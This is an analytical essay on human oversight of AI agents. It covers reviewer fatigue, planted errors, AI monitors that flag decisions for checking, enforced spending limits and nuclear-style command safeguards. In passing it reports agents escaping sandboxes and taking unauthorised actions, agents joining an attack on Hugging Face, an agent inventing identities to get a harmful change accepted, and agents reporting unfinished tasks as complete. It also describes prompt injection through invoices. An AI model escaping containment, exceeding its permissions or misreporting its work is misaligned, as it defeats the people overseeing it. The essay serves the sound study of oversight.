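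An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where software adds images of dangerous objects to X-rays. Anthropic's study used the same principle, and most testers missed the planted commands.

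Assessing one reviewer takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the organisation could not tell a mediocre reviewer from an excellent one. Combining the results of a whole team would give a useful estimate of the team's detection rate much sooner.

Planted errors can also change how people react to real ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the organisation plants ten more. Ten of the 11 dangerous requests will then be tests, and a reviewer who knows this may take a real danger less seriously. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately afterwards which errors were planted might protect their trust in the agent, but it would not remove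 the suspicion that the next danger is another test.

Software could also look for signs of declining attention in ordinary work by recording whether reviewers spend less time on requests while approving just as many, or whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to meet it as a target. A reviewer judged by time could leave requests open while doing something else, and one judged by rejections could reject harmless actions. Reporting only team totals would reduce both problems, but it wouldn't show which person needs a break.

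### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Breaks and rotation don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. Reviewers could switch tasks, or alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. But a new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. If reviewers change every hour and each needs 20 minutes to catch up, the person in charge lacks a full picture for a third of the time. The next reviewer could start before the previous one leaves, as the plant operators did, but the overlap requires extra staff time.

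To keep their skills, reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Training cannot cover every fault, since some are unknown, but people can practise working out what to do with limited information. She saw a "final irony" in that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Employers may resist setting aside time for this practice, since they bought the system to save time.

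Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and to remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Both changes address the reviewer's intention to do the job. But the developer who wants the task finished also knows best what the instruction meant, so a separate reviewer may have to guess. For high-stakes work, the developer could confirm that an action matches the request while someone else decides whether the risk is acceptable.

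Mitchell and colleagues intend the remedies to work in combination but do not test the combination. Breaks and separate roles have an advantage over thinking exercises because they do not depend on how alert the reviewer is. Planted errors share this advantage, but they only detect a problem, so someone still has to act on the result.

### Finding the decisions that need checking

Even a rested and motivated reviewer cannot read everything an agent does. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) studies AI monitors that pick out the few decisions a user should verify and show the evidence for them. It presents a benchmark, AgentMonBench, and a way of organising the evidence, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG).

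The benchmark has three test sets of 100 examples each, all from software engineering. For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task documents, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify. For SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project so that the code contradicted its document but still passed the existing tests. For instance, a program that should accept only exact answers also accepts similar ones. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

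EBG first divides the record into small pieces of evidence, each with a link to its source. In a coding session, a piece is either a paragraph written by the agent or a tool call with its result. Ordinary software then groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it reported. It also groups related activities into tasks and marks the connections between them in a graph. This software does not use a language model, so it cannot invent evidence at this stage. A language model then reads the graph and decides what the user should check.

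Sun and colleagues tested eight models with EBG and with the original material. The best scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Test set | What the score measures | Original material | With EBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements without adding wrong ones | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed code | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace | Describing the decision that needed checking | 0.513 | 0.518 |

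The best FeedbackTrace score hardly changed, but seven of the eight models improved. EBG also helped with the longest third of the sessions, where three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 53% of cases, up from 42% with the original record.

Every example contained something to find, so these scores do not measure how often a monitor would interrupt people unnecessarily. A separate test therefore mixed 50 examples that needed the user's attention with 50 that did not. On real sessions with EBG, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so it missed little but would still leave users with most of the examples to review.

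### Three important decisions in 300 steps

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to speed up a shop's nightly invoicing. The agent takes 300 steps, mostly searches, small edits and test runs, and finishes with all the tests passing. Three of its decisions matter. It skips customers whose records have no postcode, rounds tax once per invoice instead of once per item, and checks the payment service using a saved response instead of contacting the service.

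At one minute per step, reading the whole record would take five hours. Suppose EBG groups the steps into 30 activities, and the three important decisions fall in different activities. If the monitor performs as well on each activity as GLM-5.3 did on whole sessions, it will flag an average of 1.6 of the three activities with important decisions and 4.3 of the other 27. The developer then has about six activities to read, more than a quarter of which contain an important decision. Six activities chosen at random would contain an average of 0.6 important decisions.

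Grouping greatly reduces false alarms. At the same rates, a monitor that judged all 300 steps separately would produce about 48 false alarms and the same 1.6 correct ones. Even with grouping, if the monitor's misses were independent, it would find all three decisions in only about 16% of cases (0.54³). A developer who read only the flagged activities would usually approve at least one important decision without seeing it.

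The developer would also rely on an AI system to select evidence, so the team should check a random sample of the unflagged activities, as with the rejected job applicants. The example is only a rough guide to real performance, because GLM-5.3's rates come from whole sessions, half of which contained a decision that needed attention.

Sun and colleagues also built EBG into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier but was not told whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without EBG, Codex chose the setting with 80% accuracy but only 33% recall, and explained its assumption afterwards. With EBG, it asked the user before choosing. The user also preferred accuracy, so the answer supported the same choice, but the user rather than the agent had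 decided which measure mattered more.

In another task, Codex without EBG recommended a new model that had classified 90 of 120 examples correctly, compared with 86 for the original. With EBG, it found that eight of the 80 training examples added for the new model came from the test data, and it kept the original. These cases show how such a review could help, but each task ran only once with EBG and once without, and the researchers had chosen tasks with known problems.

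The study did not test human reviewers, so it cannot show that people make better decisions with the evidence. FeedbackTrace also leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed. AI models judged many of the answers, although human reviewers checked the reference solutions and agreed on over 92% of them in each test set. The monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

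### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. One is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

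People adapt to some extent. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treats some shortcuts as inevitable and asks which are worth keeping. Reading a plan before a low-risk edit may be a sensible shortcut, but relying on passing tests would be dangerous for a change like those in SilentSwap. Adaptation is more likely to help if reviewers find out what their shortcuts miss, and they rarely do without planted errors or later checks.

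### Are better tools enough?

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and records will solve the problem, and several of their own remedies are tools. But they argue that people still need the attention and skill to use an explanation, and that explanations can encourage misplaced trust. Exhausted reviewers also need time off, which software cannot give them.

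The meal experiment supports this proposal. People over-relied less when they had to decide first, ask for the explanation or wait for it, even though the explanation was the same, so its quality was not the only thing that mattered. AI monitors have a comparable weakness. In every failure that Sun and colleagues analysed on FeedbackTrace, the monitor had the relevant evidence but still misjudged the decision. Better tools are not a substitute for changing the reviewer's job, but they are still worth developing, since an AI reviewer made much better decisions with Wu and colleagues' report on a command's effects.

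### Will alignment make oversight unnecessary?

The remaining objection is that people will no longer need to oversee agents once alignment succeeds and AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws require oversight now. They also think a perfect agent is unrealistic because different users want conflicting things. Training on people's preferences could make matters worse if tired reviewers supply the ratings, so developers would have to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people reviewed the work.

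The legal reply shows that oversight is compulsory but not that it is useful. The point about conflicting aims is more convincing. Even an agent that acts only to help cannot know whether a user prefers accuracy or recall if the user has not decided. Better alignment might make it ask at the right moment, but a person would still have to answer.

Checking for mistakes, by contrast, could eventually take more time than it is worth. Suppose only one task in 10,000 contains a serious error and each review takes five minutes. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would spend about 830 hours per error caught, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that real reviewers would miss many errors that rare. Those hours would be hard to justify for code that a developer can restore in minutes, but not for an air strike.

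## Proposals to set limits in advance, some borrowed from nuclear command

People can decide before an agent starts work what it may access, spend, change or delegate, and have software outside the agent enforce those limits, instead of deciding on actions as it works. A reviewer who has to find one serious error in 10,000 tasks will probably miss it, but a spending limit works even when people are tired. Nuclear weapons have had safeguards of this kind since the 1960s, such as coded locks that block anyone without the code even if the guard is asleep.

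### How software enforces a limit

A rule in an agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than 2,000 euros", works only if the language model interprets it correctly. If the payment service itself refuses larger payments, the limit holds however the model interprets the rule.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a general design for such limits. Developers write a specification that lists the agents, their tools and data, and the points where a person must give permission. The specification also defines a "behavioral envelope", meaning everything the application is allowed to do. One program coordinates the work and controls whether agents may change the application, for example by adding another agent. A second layer of software between the parts checks their requests against the envelope and records them for audit, so the limits don't depend on agents restraining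 themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of the main mechanisms, which shows that the design can run but not how well it would withstand an agent that looks for gaps.

Some of the components already exist. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention AgentBound, which applies access rules to the servers that provide agents' tools, and Sandlock, which restricts the files and network connections available to code that an agent runs. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments with rules for files, passwords and outside networks.

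A limit on one agent does little if the agent can hand the work to another. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical military example. An operator finds that some data is unreliable and suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent that had received part of the work keeps changing shipments through a separate service. To prevent this, a system could make every delegated permission depend on the original one, so that withdrawing the original cancels the rest. The article recommends that defence organisations test this under stress and confirm the result with independent records.

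An enforced limit can also fail to prevent harm if it permits more than people intended. The same article describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 runs. One agent submitted a harmful change to a public software project and invented identities to get it accepted, but the human maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it said that this agent had not directly escaped the test environment.

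Armed forces have long decided in advance when units may fire. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, a 2026 opinion column in The Blaze, describes three standing orders. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at any target not positively identified as friendly. The column argues that these orders also suit autonomous weapons. A commander might choose one of the two looser orders during a war in the Taiwan Strait, with few civilian ships nearby, and "weapons hold" in a crowded city. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* similarly describes a commander who delegates control to a machine within a defined area but keeps all responsibility for the mission.

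Ordinary software can enforce only some of these limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that confine each engagement to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A program can check those limits against a clock and a map. But the weapon's classifier determines whether a target is "positively identified as hostile", so what the order permits in practice depends on the classifier's accuracy.

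### Anticipatory oversight

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a philosophical account of deciding in advance. They define anticipatory oversight as oversight that a person exercises before the agent acts, by specifying a "normative agenda" and refining it after seeing what the agent did. The agenda has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which has priority if they conflict;
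- the actions, tools, data and contacts that it may or may not use;
- the values, duties and institutional norms that should guide it where the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation.

Their main example is an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would reject this pattern, although no single refusal looked wrong. If she approved every message, the agent would save her little time. She could instead give students priority in the agenda, read the week's refusals together and revise her instructions.

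External controls can enforce only part of such an agenda. Software can block an email to an address that isn't on a list, but it can't check whether the agent gives mentoring enough weight. Baum and colleagues therefore also rely on training that makes the model responsive to the agenda, and on constraints built into its decision process. If no available mechanism can make an agent follow the agenda, they regard it as a statement of intent rather than working oversight.

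### Why it could still count as human oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who writes rules and then leaves is still overseeing the system, not only designing it, because that person still influences what the agent does, though at a different time. They also count writing the next agenda as part of running the system, since each task has its own short cycle in which the person specifies the work, the agent acts and the person inspects the result.

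They support this with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor has five functions: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Automation makes monitoring harder, so supervisors have to do more of their useful work before and after the machine acts.

They also build on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition of tracking, under which a system must respond to people's reasons. Some reasons concern a single action, such as braking now, while others concern a broader plan, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond to every immediate reason to brake or change lanes and still not serve that plan. People review single actions at approval gates, while an agenda can state what all the actions are for. An agent tracks the agenda if changing the agenda would change the agent's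 behaviour, which an organisation could test.

Anticipatory oversight works alongside intervention during a task. The person uses the agenda to set in advance when the agent has to stop and ask for a decision.

Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for harm within their role, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable means having to explain and justify the arrangement, and the person is to blame only if they have neither a justification nor an excuse. If the agent's provider supplied a mechanism that failed, the provider is fully answerable as well. Separating answerability from blame could protect people from being blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, but only if employers respect the distinction when something goes wrong.

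Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act. Records that people can compare with the agenda help them monitor the system and detect anomalies. An agenda written as reasons helps them interpret the system's output. Being able to revise the agenda, together with automatic alerts and hand-offs to a person, helps them override or stop the system. The deployer could be responsible for writing the agenda under Article 26, while the provider would have to design a system that can follow one. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda might count as a "substantial modification", which would give the deployer a provider's duties.

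This reading is more convincing for monitoring than for overriding. Article 14 refers to reversing an output "in any particular situation", but a revised agenda affects only what the agent does next, so a hiring manager who improves the agenda in June does not reverse a rejection sent in May. To meet that part of the Article, an organisation still needs hand-offs and a stop function that work during the task.

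### Nobody can foresee every situation

People who set limits in advance usually have time to think, which helps them judge well. But they know fewer of the facts than someone who decides later, because the situation has not yet arisen. An agent with general tools will also encounter situations its user never imagined.

Baum and colleagues accept this but reply that an agenda only has to state what the person can make explicit now, in a form that can be revised when inspection reveals a gap. They think no agenda can be complete, because a sensible rule can fail when new facts come up. For example, the research leader may want the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but then want an exception when one comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist.

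The reply works for mistakes that people can notice and repair. For example, the leader can invite the students back after a week. But in another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the same agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each time for a plausible reason. Friday's inspection may improve the agenda, but nobody can take back the manuscript once it has been sent. If people learn where a limit belongs only by seeing the agent cross it, they must be able to tolerate the first mistake.

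For consequential actions, listing what the agent may do is therefore safer than listing what it may not. The leader can't foresee everyone who shouldn't receive the manuscript, but she can name the three people who should. The software then blocks every other recipient, including those she never thought of. But it also blocks legitimate uses she didn't foresee, and the agent has to ask about these. A very short list would bring back the stream of approval requests that the limits were supposed to replace.

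Baum and colleagues also warn that agendas and inspection records can satisfy a regulator without changing how the agent behaves. Employers would have to allow time for inspection. The account covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not agents that negotiate with each other or supervision shared by several people.

### A payment limit with numbers

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. A separate payment service refuses any payment above 2,000 euros and any that would take the total above 10,000 euros in 24 hours. Two employees must consent before the agent can pay a new payee. If the company discovers errors after three days, it has lost at most 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 euros. In general:

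maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the payments

The company does not have to predict what will go wrong, because the same maximum applies whether the agent misreads an invoice, has a software fault or is manipulated by a prompt injection. This holds as long as the agent cannot change the limit or pay by another route.

The limit on each payment would not by itself cap the total, because many small payments add up. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay the same 1,900-euro invoice every ten minutes. Each payment is within the limit, but the agent would make 144 of them a day, a total of 273,600 euros.

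| Limits in force | Paid in error in one day | Paid in error in three days |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros a payment | 273,600 euros | 820,800 euros |
| The same, plus 10,000 euros a day for each agent, with five agents making this mistake | 47,500 euros | 142,500 euros |
| The same, plus 10,000 euros a day for the whole account | 9,500 euros | 28,500 euros |

The daily limit must apply to the account because an agent could otherwise multiply its allowance by delegating. It should also cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, errors that last from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday fall on four calendar days and could cost 40,000 euros.

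The consent rule controls where the money goes because a supplier will often return an overpayment, but a criminal won't return stolen money. A fraudster may pose as an existing supplier and give a new account number, so a change of bank details should count as a new payee. The two employees should check separately, and one should call a number the company already had.

A company can choose between a lower limit and faster detection. A company that can afford to lose 20,000 euros needs a daily limit of about 6,700 euros if it takes three days to find errors, but could set the limit at 20,000 euros if it finds them within a day. Even a modest limit allows large losses when detection is slow. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover that its agents had accessed the Australian Medicare portal. Over that time, a limit of 10,000 euros a day would allow losses of 440,000 to 740,000 euros.

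The maximum limits only the money paid out. If wrong payments use up the day's allowance, the agent can't pay the right suppliers, and one of them may stop delivering.

Cumulative limits suit payments because software can add up the losses before it allows the next payment. Harm from disclosed secrets can't be added up this way. A single message can reveal a password or a planned merger, and the recipient can make any number of copies, so the number of messages is a poor measure of the harm. Cumulative limits don't work for physical harm either, because the first wrong dose of a drug may kill the patient. In these cases people have to limit what the agent can access or do, for example by keeping it from seeing merger plans or changing prescriptions.

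### Torges's argument about automated armies

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, is about losing control of a whole armed force. Military orders pass down a hierarchy, and each level divides them into smaller ones. An order to take an island eventually becomes an order to steer a particular ship to particular coordinates. Subordinates generally obey, but they have a little room to question or delay an order, or to refuse one that is clearly unlawful, so a corrupt order does not automatically reach everyone below.

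If AI systems that always obey replace these people, that protection disappears. Torges expects the change to begin with pilots who each direct a handful of autonomous drones from their own aircraft, in place of human pilots who might have hesitated or refused. Next, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress air defences in a sector and divide the work among the others. In the extreme case, one person commands a fully automated force. A hacker, a commander planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to capture only one point to control all of it. The danger grows well before that, as fewer and fewer points control a decisive share of the force.

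Current agents do not fit the assumption of perfect obedience. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But hundreds took part, so an army could not count on its agents to refuse a bad order either.

Torges doubts that armies will simply avoid concentrating control, because autonomous systems promise more capability at lower cost and a rival's progress may force others to follow. He therefore proposes three types of safeguard that nuclear states developed for a similar problem, a few people in control of overwhelming force:

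- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected systems for passing orders on.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one part can reach and avoids a weakness that all parts share, so that one compromised part causes a partial catastrophe and not a total one.
- Soundness of command checks the orders given at the top. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or lower levels may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

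He expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect the commanders' control against outsiders and faulty systems. Soundness constrains the commanders themselves, who typically have to agree to it.

The history of nuclear command largely supports him, since locks and paired crews restrict people below the US president, who can still order a launch alone. In China, according to AI Frontiers, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has operational authority to launch. Leaders have been willing to restrict their subordinates but reluctant to share the launch decision themselves. A legislature could make soundness a condition of funding an automated force, preferably before commanders get used to working without it.

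### Do these safeguards suit civilian agents?

Nuclear weapons are rarely used, so elaborate procedures are a small burden compared with what they protect. Civilian AI agents act often and cheaply, and a safeguard that takes someone ten minutes each time may take more time than the agent saves.

Integrity passes this test, because software can check digital signatures on thousands of orders a day with very little computing power. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission. Software outside the agents could have blocked the next step until an authorised person signed an approval.

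But unlike a missile crew, which acts only on a coded message, a payment agent has to read emails and invoices from strangers. A prompt injection in an invoice can redirect the agent even when its owner's order was genuine. For important actions, the payment service should therefore require a signed approval that names the payee and the amount, so that the agent can't use it for anything else. Checking that an order is genuine also doesn't help when the agent misunderstands it, as with the instruction to cut the storage bill.

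Containment transfers well too, since a company can give each agent separate credentials that open only the accounts it needs. Suppose a company divides its accounts equally among 20 agents, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about an 18% chance of capturing at least one agent, compared with 1% if a single agent controls everything. The chance of capturing all 20 is practically zero. On average, the attacker gains 1% of the accounts in both cases. Containment therefore makes a small loss more likely and a total loss much less likely, which is usually worthwhile for a company that could not survive losing everything.

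Avoiding a shared weakness is the difficult part. If all 20 agents run on the same model, an injection that works on one may work on the others, so the attempts are no longer independent. Using several models would help, but the company would have to test each one. Agents may also share other software, such as the internal service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of command and control (C2) for the UK's foreign ministry, found a similar problem in non-nuclear military systems, where greater connectivity can improve coordination but also gives attackers more ways in.

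The two-person rule used in nuclear command works only for rare decisions. If a company makes 600 payments a month and two people each spend ten minutes checking every one, the checks take 200 hours, and approval fatigue will probably make them unreliable. If the rule covers only payees being added for the first time, and there are six of those a month, the checks take two hours. Raising the daily limit should also require two people, because otherwise one person with the right password could remove the protection. The second party must be able to notice what the first missed, so a second agent running on the same model adds little.

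An agent could refuse clearly unlawful orders without taking up anyone's time. But most orders to a civilian agent are lawful, including many harmful ones, and the model would have to recognise those that are not. Its provider might also lose customers if it refused too often.

Resistance to such limits from the person in charge should be weaker in most companies than in an army, because a manager who gives an agent orders is rarely the highest authority. The owners or the company's bank can require a second signature even if the finance manager would rather work alone. A founder who both directs the agents and sets their rules is closer to the commander Torges has in mind.

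### The case against fully autonomous agents

The strictest way to set a limit in advance is not to build some agents at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes this position and defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the later proposal to redesign reviewers' work.

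The paper distinguishes five levels of control. At the first, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth, the agent can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to people increase with each transfer of control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

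Several of their examples do not depend on the fifth level. They point out that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. An agent with a fixed payment tool could do this without writing any code, so the danger comes from its access to the account, and the payment limits above would reduce that danger. They also describe hijacking, in which an outsider instructs an agent to pass on confidential information, then uses that information against the user or to find more victims. The agent would need only a ready-made email tool to pass the information on.

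Their historical example is the false alarm of 1980, which people identified by comparing separate warning systems. This supports keeping independent checks on a machine's conclusions, but it is little help in deciding whether a machine should write code.

They are more convincing when they warn that individually safe operations can combine harmfully and that an agent may create a process that overrides a safeguard. An agent that can write new programs has more ways to do both, and nobody can list those programs in advance.

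How much the proposal would prohibit depends on how it defines "fully autonomous". If the term covers every agent that writes and runs code, as the description of the fifth level suggests, the proposal would prohibit coding agents such as Claude Code, which many developers already use. If it covers only agents that do so "beyond predefined constraints", an agent that writes code inside enforced limits is acceptable, and the proposal comes close to Luo and Leon-Garcia's design. Even then, it is hard to tell in advance which agents can get past their limits. OpenAI put its agents in sandboxes and discovered only later that they could get out. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call for new methods to verify that agents cannot override the limits people set.

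The obvious objection to such limits is that they could sacrifice the benefits of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that accurate agents could make people more efficient as autonomy increases, though finding and fixing an agent's errors can be slow and stressful. They also cite supporters of artificial general intelligence, some of whom expect it to be fully autonomous and to bring large economic gains or help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

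How burdensome a ban is depends on what replaces the banned agent. Suppose the payment agent receives 100 invoices a year in formats that its tools can't read, and could write a short program to convert each one. If a developer has to write the programs instead, at two hours each, a ban on code-writing adds 200 hours of work a year. Alternatively, the company could run the agent's programs on an isolated computer that holds only the invoice and has no network connection or access to the bank account. This would take far less work and prevent most of the harm a bad program could do. The objection is therefore a strong one against banning all agents that write code, but it is weak against a ban on running their code without enforced limits.

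Isolation can fail, so a stricter rule still makes sense where one failure would be catastrophic. Baum and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which organisations postpone using a high-risk system until it can represent the agenda as reasons, keep records that people can compare with the agenda, and apply revisions promptly. They doubt that deployed agents currently meet these conditions, and cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete.

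A company that delays an agent loses some time and money, but an army that does the same may believe it is giving an enemy an advantage. If Torges is right about military competition, few states would on their own accept a lasting ban. They would want evidence that their rivals were complying too, and that would be as hard to get as it is for AI in nuclear command.
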